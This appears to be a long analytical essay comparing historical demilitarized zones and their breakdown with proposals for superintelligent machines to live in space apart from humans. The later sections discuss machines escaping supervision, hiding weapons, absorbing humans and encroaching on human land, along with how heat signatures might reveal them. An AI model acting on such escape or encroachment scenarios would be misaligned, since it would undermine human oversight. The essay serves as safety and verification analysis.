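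Norway changed its policy because Russia had invaded Ukraine and because Finland, which has a far longer border with Russia, had joined NATO. The mayor of the Norwegian municipality next to Russia called the restrictions pointless when Finland was training close to the border, according to Radio Canada International's *Norway eases self-imposed restrictions on NATO training*. Per Erik Solli, a former Norwegian commander, has suggested that Norway and Finland discuss common rules for allied aircraft.

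It is hard to tell how much the old limits reassured Moscow, but the new ones must reassure it less. The old meridian at 24° east gave both sides a definite line to watch. Norway has not announced the individual changes since then, and journalists worked them out from flight-tracking websites. A Russian officer who sees a British aircraft on a screen can't tell whether it is an exception or the new rule.

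### What staying would have cost

| Case | What the party gave up | What it kept | Other reasons for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1962 | Captured land in the east and a 20 km strip behind the line | Aksai Chin and the road across it | Winter, long supply lines, Western arms for India |
| Soviet Union, 1956 | The Porkkala base | Its fleet and its bases elsewhere on the Baltic | New weapons had made the base less useful |
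| Russia and China, 1997 | Forces above a ceiling | All forces within the ceiling, and long-range weapons | Russia was already cutting its army |
| Norway, from 1949 | Allied flights and exercises near Russia | Its own forces there, and NATO membership | Allies could watch the Barents Sea from elsewhere |

None of these parties clearly stayed out of a place it badly wanted mainly in order to be believed. Each kept what it valued most and could reverse its decision. Norway probably comes closest to accepting a real disadvantage to reassure others, and it is the weakest of these parties.

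Whether China's withdrawal was good evidence of limited aims depends on what an expansionist China would have done in the same position. Suppose that in 1962 India saw a 50% chance that China wanted no more land, and a 90% chance that China would withdraw if so. If staying was so difficult that an expansionist China would also have had an 80% chance of withdrawing, seeing the troops leave should raise India's estimate only to 53%. If staying was easy, and an expansionist China had only a 20% chance of withdrawing, the estimate should rise to 82%. These invented numbers illustrate why the argument about winter matters so much.

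An observer can learn more from the parts of a withdrawal that go beyond what convenience requires. For China, these were leaving Tawang and pulling back the extra 20 km. China's halt to patrols in 1959 may be better evidence that it wanted to avoid conflict, since no winter offensive or long supply line forced it. However, the halt lasted only until India moved into the unpatrolled area.

A party that stays away for convenience may still stay away for a long time, as Porkkala shows, but its neighbours need to watch for anything that makes returning easier or more attractive. When China resumed its patrols near the Indian frontier before the war, it also ordered faster work on roads to the forward areas. The roads may have been the more useful warning, because they make it easier to supply an army for years, whereas a patrol can turn back in a day.

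## How do separations break down?

Nobody can say exactly when China's 20 km gap in the Himalayas disappeared. Other separations ended on a known date while other governments watched, which makes it easier to work out what failed.

### The Rhineland, 1936

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from keeping troops or fortifications west of the Rhine or within 50 km of its eastern bank. France enforced this at first. When Germany sent extra troops into the Ruhr in April 1920 to put down a workers' uprising, French soldiers occupied Frankfurt and Darmstadt and stayed until those troops left.

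In the Locarno treaties of 1925, Germany accepted the demilitarized zone in the Rhineland again, this time by negotiation, and got an earlier end to the Allied occupation in return. The last Allied soldiers left in 1930. After that, France could answer a violation only by sending troops in from its own territory.

Britain had about three months' warning before German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936. *The British Perception of the Remilitarization of the Rhineland, 1936* (Huang, 1973) dates the first report of a possible crisis to December 1935. The Foreign Office took until mid-February to decide that a crisis was coming, and the government settled on a policy only on 9 March, two days after the troops arrived. Huang, who worked in the British archives, found that the belief that the Rhineland was German land gradually outweighed all others in these discussions.

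On 7 March Hitler told the Reichstag that Germany had restored its full sovereignty in the zone, and German diplomats informed the other Locarno powers. Some 19 battalions marched in, with orders to withdraw if France acted, according to History Today's *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland*. Only three crossed to the west bank of the Rhine.

Germany announced this violation, so nobody had to detect it, but counting the soldiers was harder. Germany had been allowed to keep police in the zone and had secretly given some of them military weapons and training. At noon on 7 March the police became four infantry divisions, according to *Rhineland Occupation*, an annotated bibliography. French estimates of the German force reached 265,000, while another Allied estimate was 35,000.

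The French commander, General Maurice Gamelin, told his government that it would have to mobilize fully to challenge Germany, at a cost of 30 million francs a day. France was in a financial crisis and had an election coming, and Britain would not help. Germany also offered to rejoin the League of Nations and sign new pacts, which drew the other powers into long negotiations that produced no agreement.

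Parker (1956), in *The First Capitulation*, judges that a large French attack would probably have succeeded. He quotes General Alfred Jodl, who said at the Nuremberg trials that the French covering army alone "could have blown us to pieces". Jodl had a reason to exaggerate, because he was a defendant and cited the German force's weakness to show that Germany had no aggressive intention. But the orders to withdraw suggest that Hitler's generals did not expect to win either.

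The occupation let Germany assemble an army for an attack in the west about 100 miles (160 km) farther forward. France lost the warning that this distance had given it.

### "After Detection—What?"

In January 1961, while governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that even a very high chance of detection would not deter a country that "thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

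We can express his point as a sum. Let *q* be the chance that others detect a violation, *a* the chance that they then respond effectively, *G* what the violator gains if nobody does, and *L* what it loses if somebody does. The violation is worth

(1 − *qa*) × *G* − *qa* × *L*

Better sensors hardly help when a response is unlikely. With invented values of 10 for *G*, 20 for *L* and 10% for *a*, the chance of a response, a violation is worth 8.5 when the chance of detection is 50%, and still 7 when detection is certain. If detection is certain and *a* rises to 50%, the violation is worth −5.

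The kind of response matters too. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) distinguished between military measures that only restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement and measures that go further. If the injured country only restores that situation, *L* is just the cost of the attempt, so a cheat has little to lose. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He concluded that governments must be visibly ready to spend more on defence and to risk a more intense arms race. In 1936 France was not ready to pay for a mobilization, let alone risk a war.

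He doubted that world opinion would do much, because people forget quickly. Roberts adds that the other members of an agreement may not join in punishing a violation that does not endanger them. Britain had guaranteed the Rhineland zone, but few people in Britain felt threatened by German soldiers in Cologne.

A determined response to a violation can work even after a long delay. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the Soviet Union and the United States to build new early-warning radars only at the edges of their territory, facing outwards. The Soviet Union then built a huge one in the middle of Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. According to Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, the Soviet leaders knew that the Americans would probably find it and expected a response they could tolerate. The United States demanded for more than six years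 that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar, and it eventually did. Koch and her co-authors concede that the Soviet leaders might have resisted longer if Mikhail Gorbachev had not come to power.

### Encroachment between Israel and Syria

Hitler took the whole Rhineland zone at once. The political scientist Dan Altman calls this kind of move a fait accompli, in which a state takes a limited gain without asking and leaves its opponent to accept the loss or escalate. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), he counted 112 seizures of territory between 1918 and 2016, compared with 13 cases in which a public threat made a state hand territory over.

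Encroachment is a series of small faits accomplis. Suppose the defender would lose 10 in a fight and loses 2 with each step it lets pass. No single step is worth fighting over, but after ten steps the defender has lost 20. The defender can avoid this only by treating an early step as a sign of later ones, and its allies may then think it is overreacting.

Israel and Syria spent 18 years in this situation. Under their armistice of July 1949, the Syrian army left land it had captured west of the old border of Palestine, and this land became three demilitarized zones covering about 66 km². Neither army could enter, but civilians could return to their farms and villages, where local police would keep order. The UN officer who chaired the Mixed Armistice Commission was to oversee the return to normal life.

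The agreement barred soldiers from the demilitarized zones but allowed civilian machinery such as tractors. Early in 1951 Israel began to drain the marshes around Lake Hula, and some of the work was on Arab-owned land in the central zone. The owners refused to give up their land, and people died in the clashes that followed. In May the Security Council told Israel to stop work in the zone until the commission's chairman could arrange an agreement. Israel soon resumed work on land that did not belong to the Arab owners. It also refused to discuss the zones in the commission because it claimed sovereignty over them.

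The pattern continued with farming. In a 1976 interview published after his death, Moshe Dayan, a former Israeli chief of staff and defence minister, said Israel would send a tractor to plough somewhere in the zone, knowing that the Syrians would eventually shoot, and would send it farther if they didn't. He blamed Israel for at least 80% of the clashes, but this is one man's recollection, and some Israeli historians think he exaggerated. Syria also encroached on the zones and held on to several parts of them, including the hot springs at al-Hamma.

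On 7 April 1967, an exchange of fire over a tractor grew into an air battle in which Israel shot down six Syrian fighters. Two months later, Israel captured the Golan Heights, and the demilitarized zones no longer mattered.

UN observers saw and reported most of these steps, but they had no agreed definition of normal civilian life to judge them against, and one side refused to attend the meetings. Syria's quickest way to respond was to open fire, which made it a violator too.

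One response did succeed. In September 1953 Israel started digging a canal in the central zone to divert water from the Jordan, and ignored a UN order to stop. The United States suspended economic aid, and Israel halted the work within weeks, eventually drawing the water from the Sea of Galilee instead. Withholding aid worked where UN resolutions had not because Israel valued the aid more than a canal in that particular place.

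### Tunnels under the Korean zone

In Korea, both armies watched the surface closely, especially after 31 North Korean commandos walked through the demilitarized zone in January 1968 and came within a few hundred metres of the president's residence in Seoul. South Korea and the United States then built a continuous fence along the zone's southern edge. A few years later, North Korea started digging tunnels under the zone.

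In November 1974 a South Korean patrol inside the demilitarized zone noticed steam rising from the ground and found a tunnel less than half a metre below the surface. Days later a booby trap killed an American officer and a South Korean marine who were exploring it. Searchers found a second tunnel in March 1975, a third in October 1978 and a fourth in March 1990. All four started in the North and extended between about 400 m and 1.1 km past the demarcation line.

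South Korea took four years to find the third tunnel, even with an informant's help. A North Korean who defected in 1974 said he had worked on tunnels and indicated roughly where to look. South Korean engineers drilled a line of boreholes there and waited. In June 1978 an underground explosion forced water out of one of the holes, and four months later the engineers broke through into a passage 73 m down, about 2 m wide and 2 m high.

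North Korea first denied having dug the tunnel and later called it a coal mine. Somebody had blackened the walls to look like coal, but the rock is granite.

The South Korean army estimated that 30,000 soldiers an hour could come through the passage, which seems too high. Soldiers walking three abreast at 5 km/h, with a metre between rows, would come through at 15,000 an hour, and three abreast is already crowded in a passage 2 m wide. Even so, a division could get behind the front line overnight.

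The zone's width gives no warning of an attack through a tunnel, because observers would notice the crossing only when soldiers came out at the far end. South Korea failed to detect tunnels for years at a time, though blocking each one was easier once it knew the location.

South Korea has announced no other tunnels since 1990, despite continued drilling. This is weak evidence that there are none, because drilling alone evidently had a low chance of finding one. Searchers found the first tunnel because of steam and the third with help from a defector.

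### Over the strip: drones and rockets

On 26 December 2022, five small North Korean drones flew across the demarcation line, and one reached the edge of the no-fly zone around the president's office in Seoul. South Korean forces fired about 100 rounds and hit nothing. They had picked up the drones on radar, but they took more than a week to establish that one had entered the no-fly zone. South Korea sent its own drones north in reply, and the United Nations Command later ruled that both sides had broken the armistice.

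In 2006, Israel fought a month-long war with Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed movement backed by Iran. UN Security Council Resolution 1701 then called for a zone in southern Lebanon where only the Lebanese state and UN peacekeepers could have weapons. The zone ran from the Israeli border to the Litani River, at most about 30 km away. Hezbollah built up its arsenal anyway, both inside the zone and north of it.

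The peacekeeping force, UNIFIL, knew about some of this. Its commander, Major General Diodato Abagnara, says its task was to support the Lebanese army and it had no mandate to disarm Hezbollah. The Lebanese army was reluctant to disarm Hezbollah because it feared a civil war. Israel therefore calls the mission a failure, while the peacekeepers say they helped keep the area calm for 17 years, until 2023. Both claims could be true, since Hezbollah could store rockets for years without firing them.

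In January 2026 the Lebanese army announced that it had finished clearing Hezbollah's weapons stores south of the Litani. Another war between Israel and Hezbollah began in March, as part of the wider war with Iran. Naharnet's *UNIFIL preparing to leave south Lebanon with still no plan* (2026) reports that UNIFIL could not stop Hezbollah's missiles or Israel's airstrikes in the two most recent wars.

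Even if the army cleared the belt as completely as it said, Hezbollah had still refused to give up its weapons in the rest of the country. A rocket with a range of 20 km has to be launched from inside the belt to reach Israel, but one with a range of 75 km can be launched from well north of the river. Israeli aircraft can attack from their own bases. Inspectors could therefore have confirmed that the belt was empty and still learned little about the danger to either side. Everybody could see the launches and airstrikes once they began. The separation failed because the belt was too narrow for the range of the weapons, and because nobody was both able and willing to remove the weapons outside it.

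### When the parties change: the Golan since 1974

The Golan strip had one of the best records of any demilitarized area. A senior UN observer told Lindley that there had been no major violation in 22 years, and the force's commander said that neither side had requested a special inspection during his year and a half there. But both armies regularly kept inspectors out of some sites, especially intelligence stations. When the inspectors found a violation, they gave the exact details only to the violator, hoping it would comply quietly. This method suited both governments, which wanted the arrangement to last.

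Syria's civil war weakened the demilitarized strip between Israeli and Syrian forces on the Golan Heights. Syrian troops and rebels fought inside the strip, and in August 2014 Islamist fighters captured 45 Fijian peacekeepers. The UN moved most of its force to the Israeli-held side and returned to its old positions only gradually. In November 2024 the UN reported that Israeli engineering works along the ceasefire line had spread into the strip.

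On 8 December 2024 the government of Bashar al-Assad fell, and Syrian soldiers abandoned their posts. Israeli troops moved into the strip the same day. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that the 1974 agreement had collapsed because the Syrian army had left, and that Israel would not let a hostile force take its place. The UN replied that the agreement was still in force. Israel had some reason to worry about who would come next, but the Syrian army's departure did not by itself end an agreement that barred both armies from the strip.

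Israel was still there two years later. A UN report recorded Israeli forces at 11 positions on the Syrian side in August 2026, according to Anadolu's *Syria’s Quneitra governor urges UN force to document Israeli violations*. In October a UN envoy told the Security Council that Israel was operating in southern Syria every day, with construction work, checkpoints, searches and detentions. Israel still enforces the ceasefire line against its own civilians, though. *UN calls on Israel to abide by 1974 Disengagement Agreement* (Gungor, 2026) also relays the envoy's account of Israeli soldiers bringing back 14 Israeli civilians who crossed the line in September.

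Syria's new government says it remains committed to the 1974 agreement and wants a full withdrawal. In October, Security Council members again called for everyone to respect the agreement (Ibrahim (2026), *UN Security Council renews call for full implementation of 1974 disengagement agreement*). The Council has kept renewing the observer force's mandate for six months at a time, and the current one runs to 31 December 2026 (Global Issues (2026), *Security Council extends critical stabilisation force in Syria*).

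The observers could see what was happening, but Syria could not push Israel out and no outside power would make it leave. This fits Lindley's view that the quiet had depended more on what the two sides wanted than on the observers. Israel stopped relying on the arrangement as soon as it no longer trusted whoever might control the other side.

### UNIFIL's last month

UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force in Lebanon, is about to lose its mandate lawfully. Under pressure from the United States and Israel, the Security Council voted in 2025 to end the mission on 31 December 2026. Lebanon wants the peacekeepers to stay, unlike Egypt, which asked its peacekeepers to leave in 1967.

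On 3 December, UNIFIL was still due to leave Lebanon after its mandate expired on 31 December (NEWSru.co.il's *31 декабря мандат миротворческой миссии UNIFIL истекает, и она покинет Ливан* (2026)). Two weeks earlier, the Security Council had reaffirmed its support for the force, but its president would not comment when reporters asked whether that support extended beyond December (Naharnet's *UN reaffirms support for force in southern Lebanon* (2026)). The force's 7,500 peacekeepers are due to begin leaving on 1 January.

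France is drafting a resolution for a new international force. American officials have suggested a civilian force or a private contractor, which Lebanon opposes. Israel's ambassador to the UN says his country trusts only its own soldiers. Meanwhile, Israel occupies large parts of southern Lebanon. About 11,000 people still live there and depend on UNIFIL convoys for contact with the rest of the country.

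### Did detection or response fail?

| Mechanism | Case | Did others detect it? | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open fait accompli | Rhineland, 1936 | Yes, Germany announced it | France and Britain would not act |
| Encroachment | Israeli–Syrian zones, 1949–67 | Yes, UN observers reported most steps | The two sides had no accepted judge, and the steps rarely cost the violator much |
| Hidden passage | Korean tunnels, 1974–90 | Only after years | Detection |
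| Weapons that cross overhead | Southern Lebanon, to 2026 | Launches and airstrikes yes, stockpiles in part | The belt was too narrow, and nobody disarmed Hezbollah |
| Loss of the arrangement's basis | Golan, 2024 | Yes, the same day | The Syrian government fell, and nobody made Israel leave |
| Loss of the arrangement's basis | UNIFIL, 2026 | Yes, the Security Council decided it openly | The Council withdrew its support |

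In most of the cases in this table, the main problem was how the other side responded to the violation. Only the Korean tunnels stayed hidden long enough for detection to be the main problem. Koch and her co-authors reached a similar conclusion from four violated agreements, including Versailles and the Krasnoyarsk case. They think unequal stakes may matter most, because in three of the four cases the violator cared more about cheating than the other side did about stopping it.

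Both sets of cases are poor evidence of how often each kind of failure happens. The cases in the table were chosen to illustrate different mechanisms, so their proportions reflect that choice. Koch and her co-authors acknowledge that their sample may be skewed because every case in it involves a violation. A government that stayed out of a zone because it expected to be caught would appear in neither set, even though the prospect of detection had worked.

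Hidden violations are also missing from the record unless somebody finds them. Suppose that 30 separations failed because nobody responded to a violation and another 30 because nobody noticed one, and that historians later learn of only 10 of the second group. They would attribute 75% of the known failures to a lack of response, when the true share was 50%.

The Rhineland and the Golan show that a violation can succeed even when everyone sees it immediately. Failures to respond are probably more common where the rule keeps whole armies out of open country, since an army is hard to hide there. The Korean tunnels are a better guide for small or buried things, and they suggest that the known cases understate how often detection fails.

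## Who has suggested that superintelligent machines live in space and leave Earth to humans?

Since at least the 1990s, writers have suggested that superintelligent machines might live in space and leave the Earth to humans. Their suggestions are easy to confuse because in each of them humans and machines end up living apart. They rest on four different ideas:

- **Banishment by law:** humans forbid minds above some limit to live on Earth.
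- **Departure by choice:** the machines, or the people who want to build them, leave because they would rather be elsewhere.
- **Drift:** humans and machines need different things and gradually end up in different places, without anyone having decided it.
- **Separation by agreement:** each side accepts that it will keep to its own territory.

Suppose a flat across the street is empty. The landlord may have evicted the tenant or agreed with him on a date to leave, or the tenant may have left for a better job or gradually moved in with a partner. The flat looks the same from the street in every case, but the tenant would break a rule by moving back in only if he had been evicted or had agreed to leave.

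### Moravec's banishment

The best-known version of banishment comes from Moravec (1993), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Age of Robots*, he expected robots to reason like humans by about 2040, and companies to run without human workers soon afterwards. People would live on taxes from these companies and would build corporate law into the companies' motives, so that even a superintelligent company would not want to cheat. "Police" clauses in that law would make the companies join forces against any rogue machine.

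Moravec worried more about humans who turned themselves into machines, because corporate law would not bind them. If governments outlawed the change, some people would make it secretly, and there could be ugly confrontations when others found out. If governments allowed it freely, the converts might trample the planet. As a compromise, he proposed letting people improve their bodies and minds within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up human legal standing, including the vote, police protection, a subsidised income and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would get enough money to set up a home in space, and complete freedom there.

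Moravec expected companies to move much of their work to space because voters would tax large and dangerous facilities on Earth, while energy and room would be cheap among the asteroids. If a parent company then failed, he said in a 1995 *Wired* interview quoted in Elon University's database of predictions, its research division would be left in space "where there's no supervision". He called the result "superintelligent wildlife".

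So even under this law, some superintelligent machines would stay on Earth, where law-abiding companies would keep working and act as the police. An inspector who found a superhuman machine in Ohio would have to find out whether its built-in laws were intact. Moravec expected robot sentries and detectives to keep order, but he did not explain how humans would check the robots.

In space, the built-in laws would matter less and less as the machines redesigned themselves without human voters. Moravec expected clashes, and thought stronger machines would often absorb weaker ones, including humans who had become machines too late to catch up. But he expected compromises and mergers to settle most conflicts, because immortal beings with long memories would rarely work with cheats. He addressed the danger to Earth in a single sentence, where he suggested widening the police clauses to support a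 planetary defence. Such a defence would have to notice an attacker in time, but he did not say what it would watch or with what instruments.

He thought the Moon might be off limits, especially to companies that would change its appearance. This limit would be easy to check because anyone with a telescope could see a large mine on the near side.

Paying emigrants gives Earth little hold over them, because once they have their money and their home in space, humans have nothing more to withhold. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a message to an online discussion list, understood Moravec to be predicting only temporary stability, in which the machines in space would leave Earth alone for some time while their abilities matured.

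### De Garis's secret colony

In *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis (2001) described a scenario in which humans leave Earth to build godlike machines, which he called "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". He expected people to divide into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who think the risk of extinction is too great. Once the Terrans had banned the work in every country, a few hundred Cosmists would move to an asteroid to continue it. They would pose as a mining company, or as a religious order that lived by mining, to explain why nobody returned to Earth.

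These colonists would go into space to avoid being watched, whereas a party that accepts separation in order to be believed wants others to watch. Distance would also protect them. A missile travelling at 20 km/s would take about 130 days to cover 225 million km, long enough for them to escape to another asteroid. De Garis thought the colonists would notice if the Terrans built missiles in the asteroid belt, because such structures are large. He also imagined the colonists having weapons small enough to hide from Earth. If he was right about both, Terran observers could follow the colony's ships and still miss its weapons. They might also be unable to tell whether the colonists were digging a mine or an underground laboratory, since both need much the same machinery.

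De Garis's Terrans reject separation. They say distance would not reduce their fears, because artilects could kill the colonists and come back to Earth. They would therefore spy on colonies in space, refuse them independence and destroy any that declared it. De Garis also suggested that they might scan the brains of people leaving Earth to catch anyone with an artificial implant. This is the most specific inspection in any of these proposals, but it is meant to stop people from leaving and would not detect a machine that came back.

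In a later conference paper with the same title, de Garis predicted that the Terrans would strike before artilects existed, because afterwards they would be too weak to win. He expected the Cosmists to anticipate the attack and be ready for it, and billions of people to die. He mentions that artilects might leave the planet and ignore humans, but only as something Terran politicians should hope for while preparing for the worst. If his prediction is right, war would come before there was any separation to check.

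The evidence for such a war is thin. De Garis reached his figure of billions of deaths by extending a trend from the Napoleonic Wars (about 1 million dead) through the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three wars are a weak basis for a forecast, and no war since 1945 has killed as many people as the Second World War. He also reported that his lecture audiences usually split about evenly on whether to build artilects. But people who attend a lecture on godlike machines may not be typical, and their votes don't show that they would kill over the question.

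The LessWrong post *Can AI Guide Humanity Without Controlling It?* suggests that a superintelligence live on a self-sustaining vessel in space, so that no government could turn it into a weapon and it would not interfere with human development. It would still talk to people, "like a teacher, not a ruler". Observers might be able to confirm the vessel's location, but that would not show whether its advice was honest, and bad advice could do harm even from space.

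### Drifting apart

Mkualquiera (2025), in *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, another LessWrong post, argues that separation could happen without a law or a decision to leave. A superintelligence would work too fast for humans to trade with it, and it would want resources that they had no use for. It would probably move to places that suit computers, such as orbital platforms, asteroids and the deep ocean. Humans would return to an economy of farming, crafts, care and art, and it might eventually seem to them as if superintelligence had never happened.

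The post gives the machine's special resources joke names such as "hyperwaffles" because humans could not understand them. If that is true, there is no evidence that the machine would prefer these resources to what humans need. Making them would also presumably take matter and energy.

Commenters raised similar objections. They argued that a machine that starts on Earth can reach resources there more easily than those in space, and that satisfying humans' increasingly refined tastes over the centuries has taken vast amounts of farming and mining. One commenter thought that a superintelligence might well block the planet's sunlight for years before it learned to do without it. Mkualquiera replied that Earth has only 0.0003% of the mass and energy in the solar system, so humans need only make it slightly harder to take apart than the rest.

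The percentage is about right, but nearly all the remaining mass is in the Sun, where nobody can mine it. Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets and roughly 2,500 times as much as the whole asteroid belt. Asteroids are still attractive because their gravity is weak, but Earth would be a significant source for a machine that needed a great deal of rock and metal.

Mkualquiera conceded that separation would fail if the machine ran short of resources early on or needed something only humans had. The transition would be extremely dangerous, and Mkualquiera agreed with a critic that it would be best not to build a superintelligence at all.

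The post calls for systems to monitor the progress of separation but does not specify what they should measure. The deep ocean would be difficult to monitor and is still part of Earth. In the comments, mkualquiera mainly describes the superintelligence monitoring humans, using few resources, chiefly to check that they respected its boundaries.

In *The Limits to AIs* (2026), an essay written "with Claude", the Italian chemist Ugo Bardi predicts for ecological reasons that most AI systems will end up in space. He starts from a 1934 experiment in which the biologist Georgii Gause put two species of single-celled animal in a flask with the same food, and one died out. Bardi expects AI systems and humans to compete for land in the same way, because solar panels and crops both need sunlight. But trees and grass also compete for light, and grass survives above the treeline, where trees grow badly.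 He thinks the machines will have a similar boundary.

Bardi's main reason is energy. A solar panel in space near Earth's orbit can receive about 1,360 watts per square metre without interruption, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. On Earth, panels work worst in cloudy, humid or far northern places, and Bardi estimates that 30–40% of the ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for humans. That is less than half, but he still expects the machines to leave most of the Earth alone. He argues that minerals for panels are scarce, so the machines would put the panels where the sunlight is strongest.

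Bardi admits that the machines might still want Earth's minerals, but he counts on gravity to make them hard to remove. Lifting 1 kg completely free of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, about 22 times as much as from the Moon. One square metre of solar panel in space, converting 20% of the light into electricity, would produce that much in less than three days. Real rockets use many times the minimum, but machines with millions of square metres of panels could probably supply the energy.

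Bardi's boundary would also be hard to use as a test of compliance. The machines might keep some land near the equator and mine whatever humans had left in the ground, so their presence there wouldn't show that they had broken an agreement. The boundary is like a treeline, which marks where growing stops being worthwhile and moves uphill when the climate warms. If the machines developed solar panels that worked well under cloud, their boundary could move into human land without anyone breaking a promise.

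Even the machines in space would be close to Earth. Drawing on current projects for data centres in low Earth orbit, Bardi expects a ring of satellites in polar orbits, which pass over nearly every part of the Earth. At an altitude of 500 km, they would be about 450,000 times closer than an asteroid 225 million km away. He proposes no way to check what they do. He believes the machines will be merciful and benevolent, though he calls this part of the essay highly speculative and accepts that his ecological argument doesn't show that they will be.

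### Zones by agreement

The physicist Max Tegmark describes a division of the Earth itself. In the scenario that Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, calls a "libertarian utopia", there are three kinds of territory:

- machine zones, full of factories and computers and without any biological life
- mixed zones, where humans, robots and hybrids live together
- human-only zones, which exclude machines with human-level general intelligence or more, as well as technologically enhanced organisms

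The zones rest on property rights. The superintelligent machines have agreed among themselves to protect everyone's property, including humans'. Early on, groups of humans banned anyone in their zones from selling land to non-humans. This scenario is therefore the closest of these to a separation by agreement, although the humans depend on the machines' agreement and have no power to enforce it.

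Tegmark says satellite footage would easily show which zone was which, and a factory complex in a human-only zone would presumably stand out. But the rule in that zone is about intelligence, and his machine minds are software that can move instantly between computers. A satellite could not show what was running on a computer in somebody's cellar. Someone would have to go in and examine it, and the residents might not understand what they found.

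Tegmark doubted that the arrangement would last. He saw no reason why several superintelligences should stay in balance for thousands of years, when they might merge or the smartest might take over. He also asked why they should respect the property of humans, whom they would not need. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had suggested that machines would respect humans as their creators. Tegmark answered that humans feel gratitude too, yet use birth control to thwart the genes that made them.

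Even machines that respected property could persuade humans to give up their land. They could offer a life of luxury in exchange for it, or encourage a political campaign to lift the ban on selling it. A parent who opposed the machines on principle might still sell a field to save a sick child. If humans sold 1% of their remaining land each year, they would have 37% left after a century and 5% after three centuries. Observers would have no violation to report because each sale in this encroachment would be lawful, unlike the UN observers between Israel and Syria, who could report a tractor on disputed land.

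The 2025 post on drift also ends up proposing agreements, including non-interference agreements over resources, diplomatic channels for boundary disputes, and ways for humans and machines to communicate. Mkualquiera explains in the comments that the first superintelligence would have a reason to interfere if humans tried to build another one to serve their economy. Both sides would therefore have to make commitments in advance, and humans would apparently have to agree not to build a rival.

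None of these writers comes closer than this to making separation a term of a treaty between humans and AI. The post does not specify a boundary, what each side may keep on the other's territory, who would inspect, or what humans would do about a violation.

It is also unclear who would sign for the machines. The minds Tegmark describes can copy themselves and merge, and those Moravec describes can split into colonies or absorb their neighbours. If a superintelligence promised to stay away from Earth and then divided into a thousand independent minds, humans would need to know whether the promise bound all of them. Even between states, the 1974 Golan agreement ran into trouble after a change of government on one side.

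### What would a machine on Earth mean?

Suppose that inspectors found a superintelligence running in a data centre in Ohio. The proposals give different answers about whether anything was wrong.

| Version | Would the machine in Ohio be a violation? |
|---|---|
| Moravec's banishment | Only if corporate law did not bind it |
| De Garis's Terran ban | Yes, and it would be one on an asteroid too |
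| Mkualquiera's drift | No, though it would suggest that the drift was incomplete |
| Bardi's treeline | No, because nobody has promised to stay away |
| Tegmark's zones | Only if that part of Ohio was a human-only zone |

None of these versions bans all superintelligences from Earth while allowing them in space. Such a rule would be the easiest to check, like other limits of zero, but it might be expensive. In Moravec's future, people live on taxes from superintelligent companies, and in Tegmark's mixed zones, many humans live on what the machines pay them for land. Banning superintelligences from Earth would put at least part of that income at risk.

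## Could humans see what a superintelligence was doing in space?

Telescopes that detect heat are the obvious instruments for a planetary defence like the one Moravec suggested. A computer turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, because a calculation stores almost no energy. On Earth, air and water carry this heat away. A machine in empty space has to radiate it as infrared light, which other people's telescopes can detect. Even a machine that encrypts its transmissions has to give off waste heat for as long as it runs.

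More efficient chips do more calculations with each watt, but every watt still ends up as heat. So an observer who measures the heat can learn how much energy a machine uses, but can only guess how many calculations it does.

### How bright is a gigawatt?

Astronomers have no experience of looking for large computers, but they have decades of experience with asteroids, which also glow in the infrared. An asteroid warms up until it radiates as much energy as it absorbs from the Sun. At Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre. An asteroid of diameter *D* catches it over a disc of area π*D*²/4, and a dark one absorbs roughly 95% of what it catches. The heat it gives off is therefore

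*P* = 0.95 × 1,361 × π*D*²/4 watts

This comes to about 1 GW for an asteroid 1 km across, which is the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor, and about 20 MW for one 140 m across. The table below shows what share of asteroids of each size astronomers have found. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) gives the shares in the first three rows. The last row compares the roughly 42,000 near-Earth asteroids now known with a model population of 6.1 million.

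| Diameter of a dark asteroid | Heat it gives off at Earth's distance from the Sun | Share of near-Earth asteroids found so far |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | Over 1 GW | About 95% |
| 140 m to 1 km | 20 MW to 1 GW | About 40% |
| 45 to 140 m | 2 to 20 MW | About 10% |
| All over 10 m | Over 100 kW | Under 1% |

The comparison probably makes a facility look too faint, because it counts only the electricity the computers use. Solar panels that are 20% efficient would have to catch 5 GW of sunlight to supply 1 GW, and most of the other 4 GW would warm the panels. The whole facility would then give off about as much heat as an asteroid 2.2 km across. A nuclear reactor would also add to the total, since it typically discards about two-thirds of its heat.

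### What the surveys find and miss

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 m across by 2020. By April 2025 the agency had found about 45%, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). In July 2019 astronomers discovered an asteroid 60 to 130 m across on the day it flew past Earth, well inside the Moon's orbit. They noticed another, 50 to 200 m across, only after it had passed Earth in June 2020.

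Two new instruments should improve these figures a lot. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will photograph most of the sky repeatedly for ten years. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (Kurlander, Bernardinelli and colleagues, 2025) simulates this survey and predicts that it will find about 72% of near-Earth objects over 140 m. NASA's NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, will launch no earlier than September 2027, and engineers were still assembling it in October 2026 (NASA, 2026). *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (2023) predicts that astronomers will have catalogued about 76% of these objects by the end of the telescope's five-year survey.

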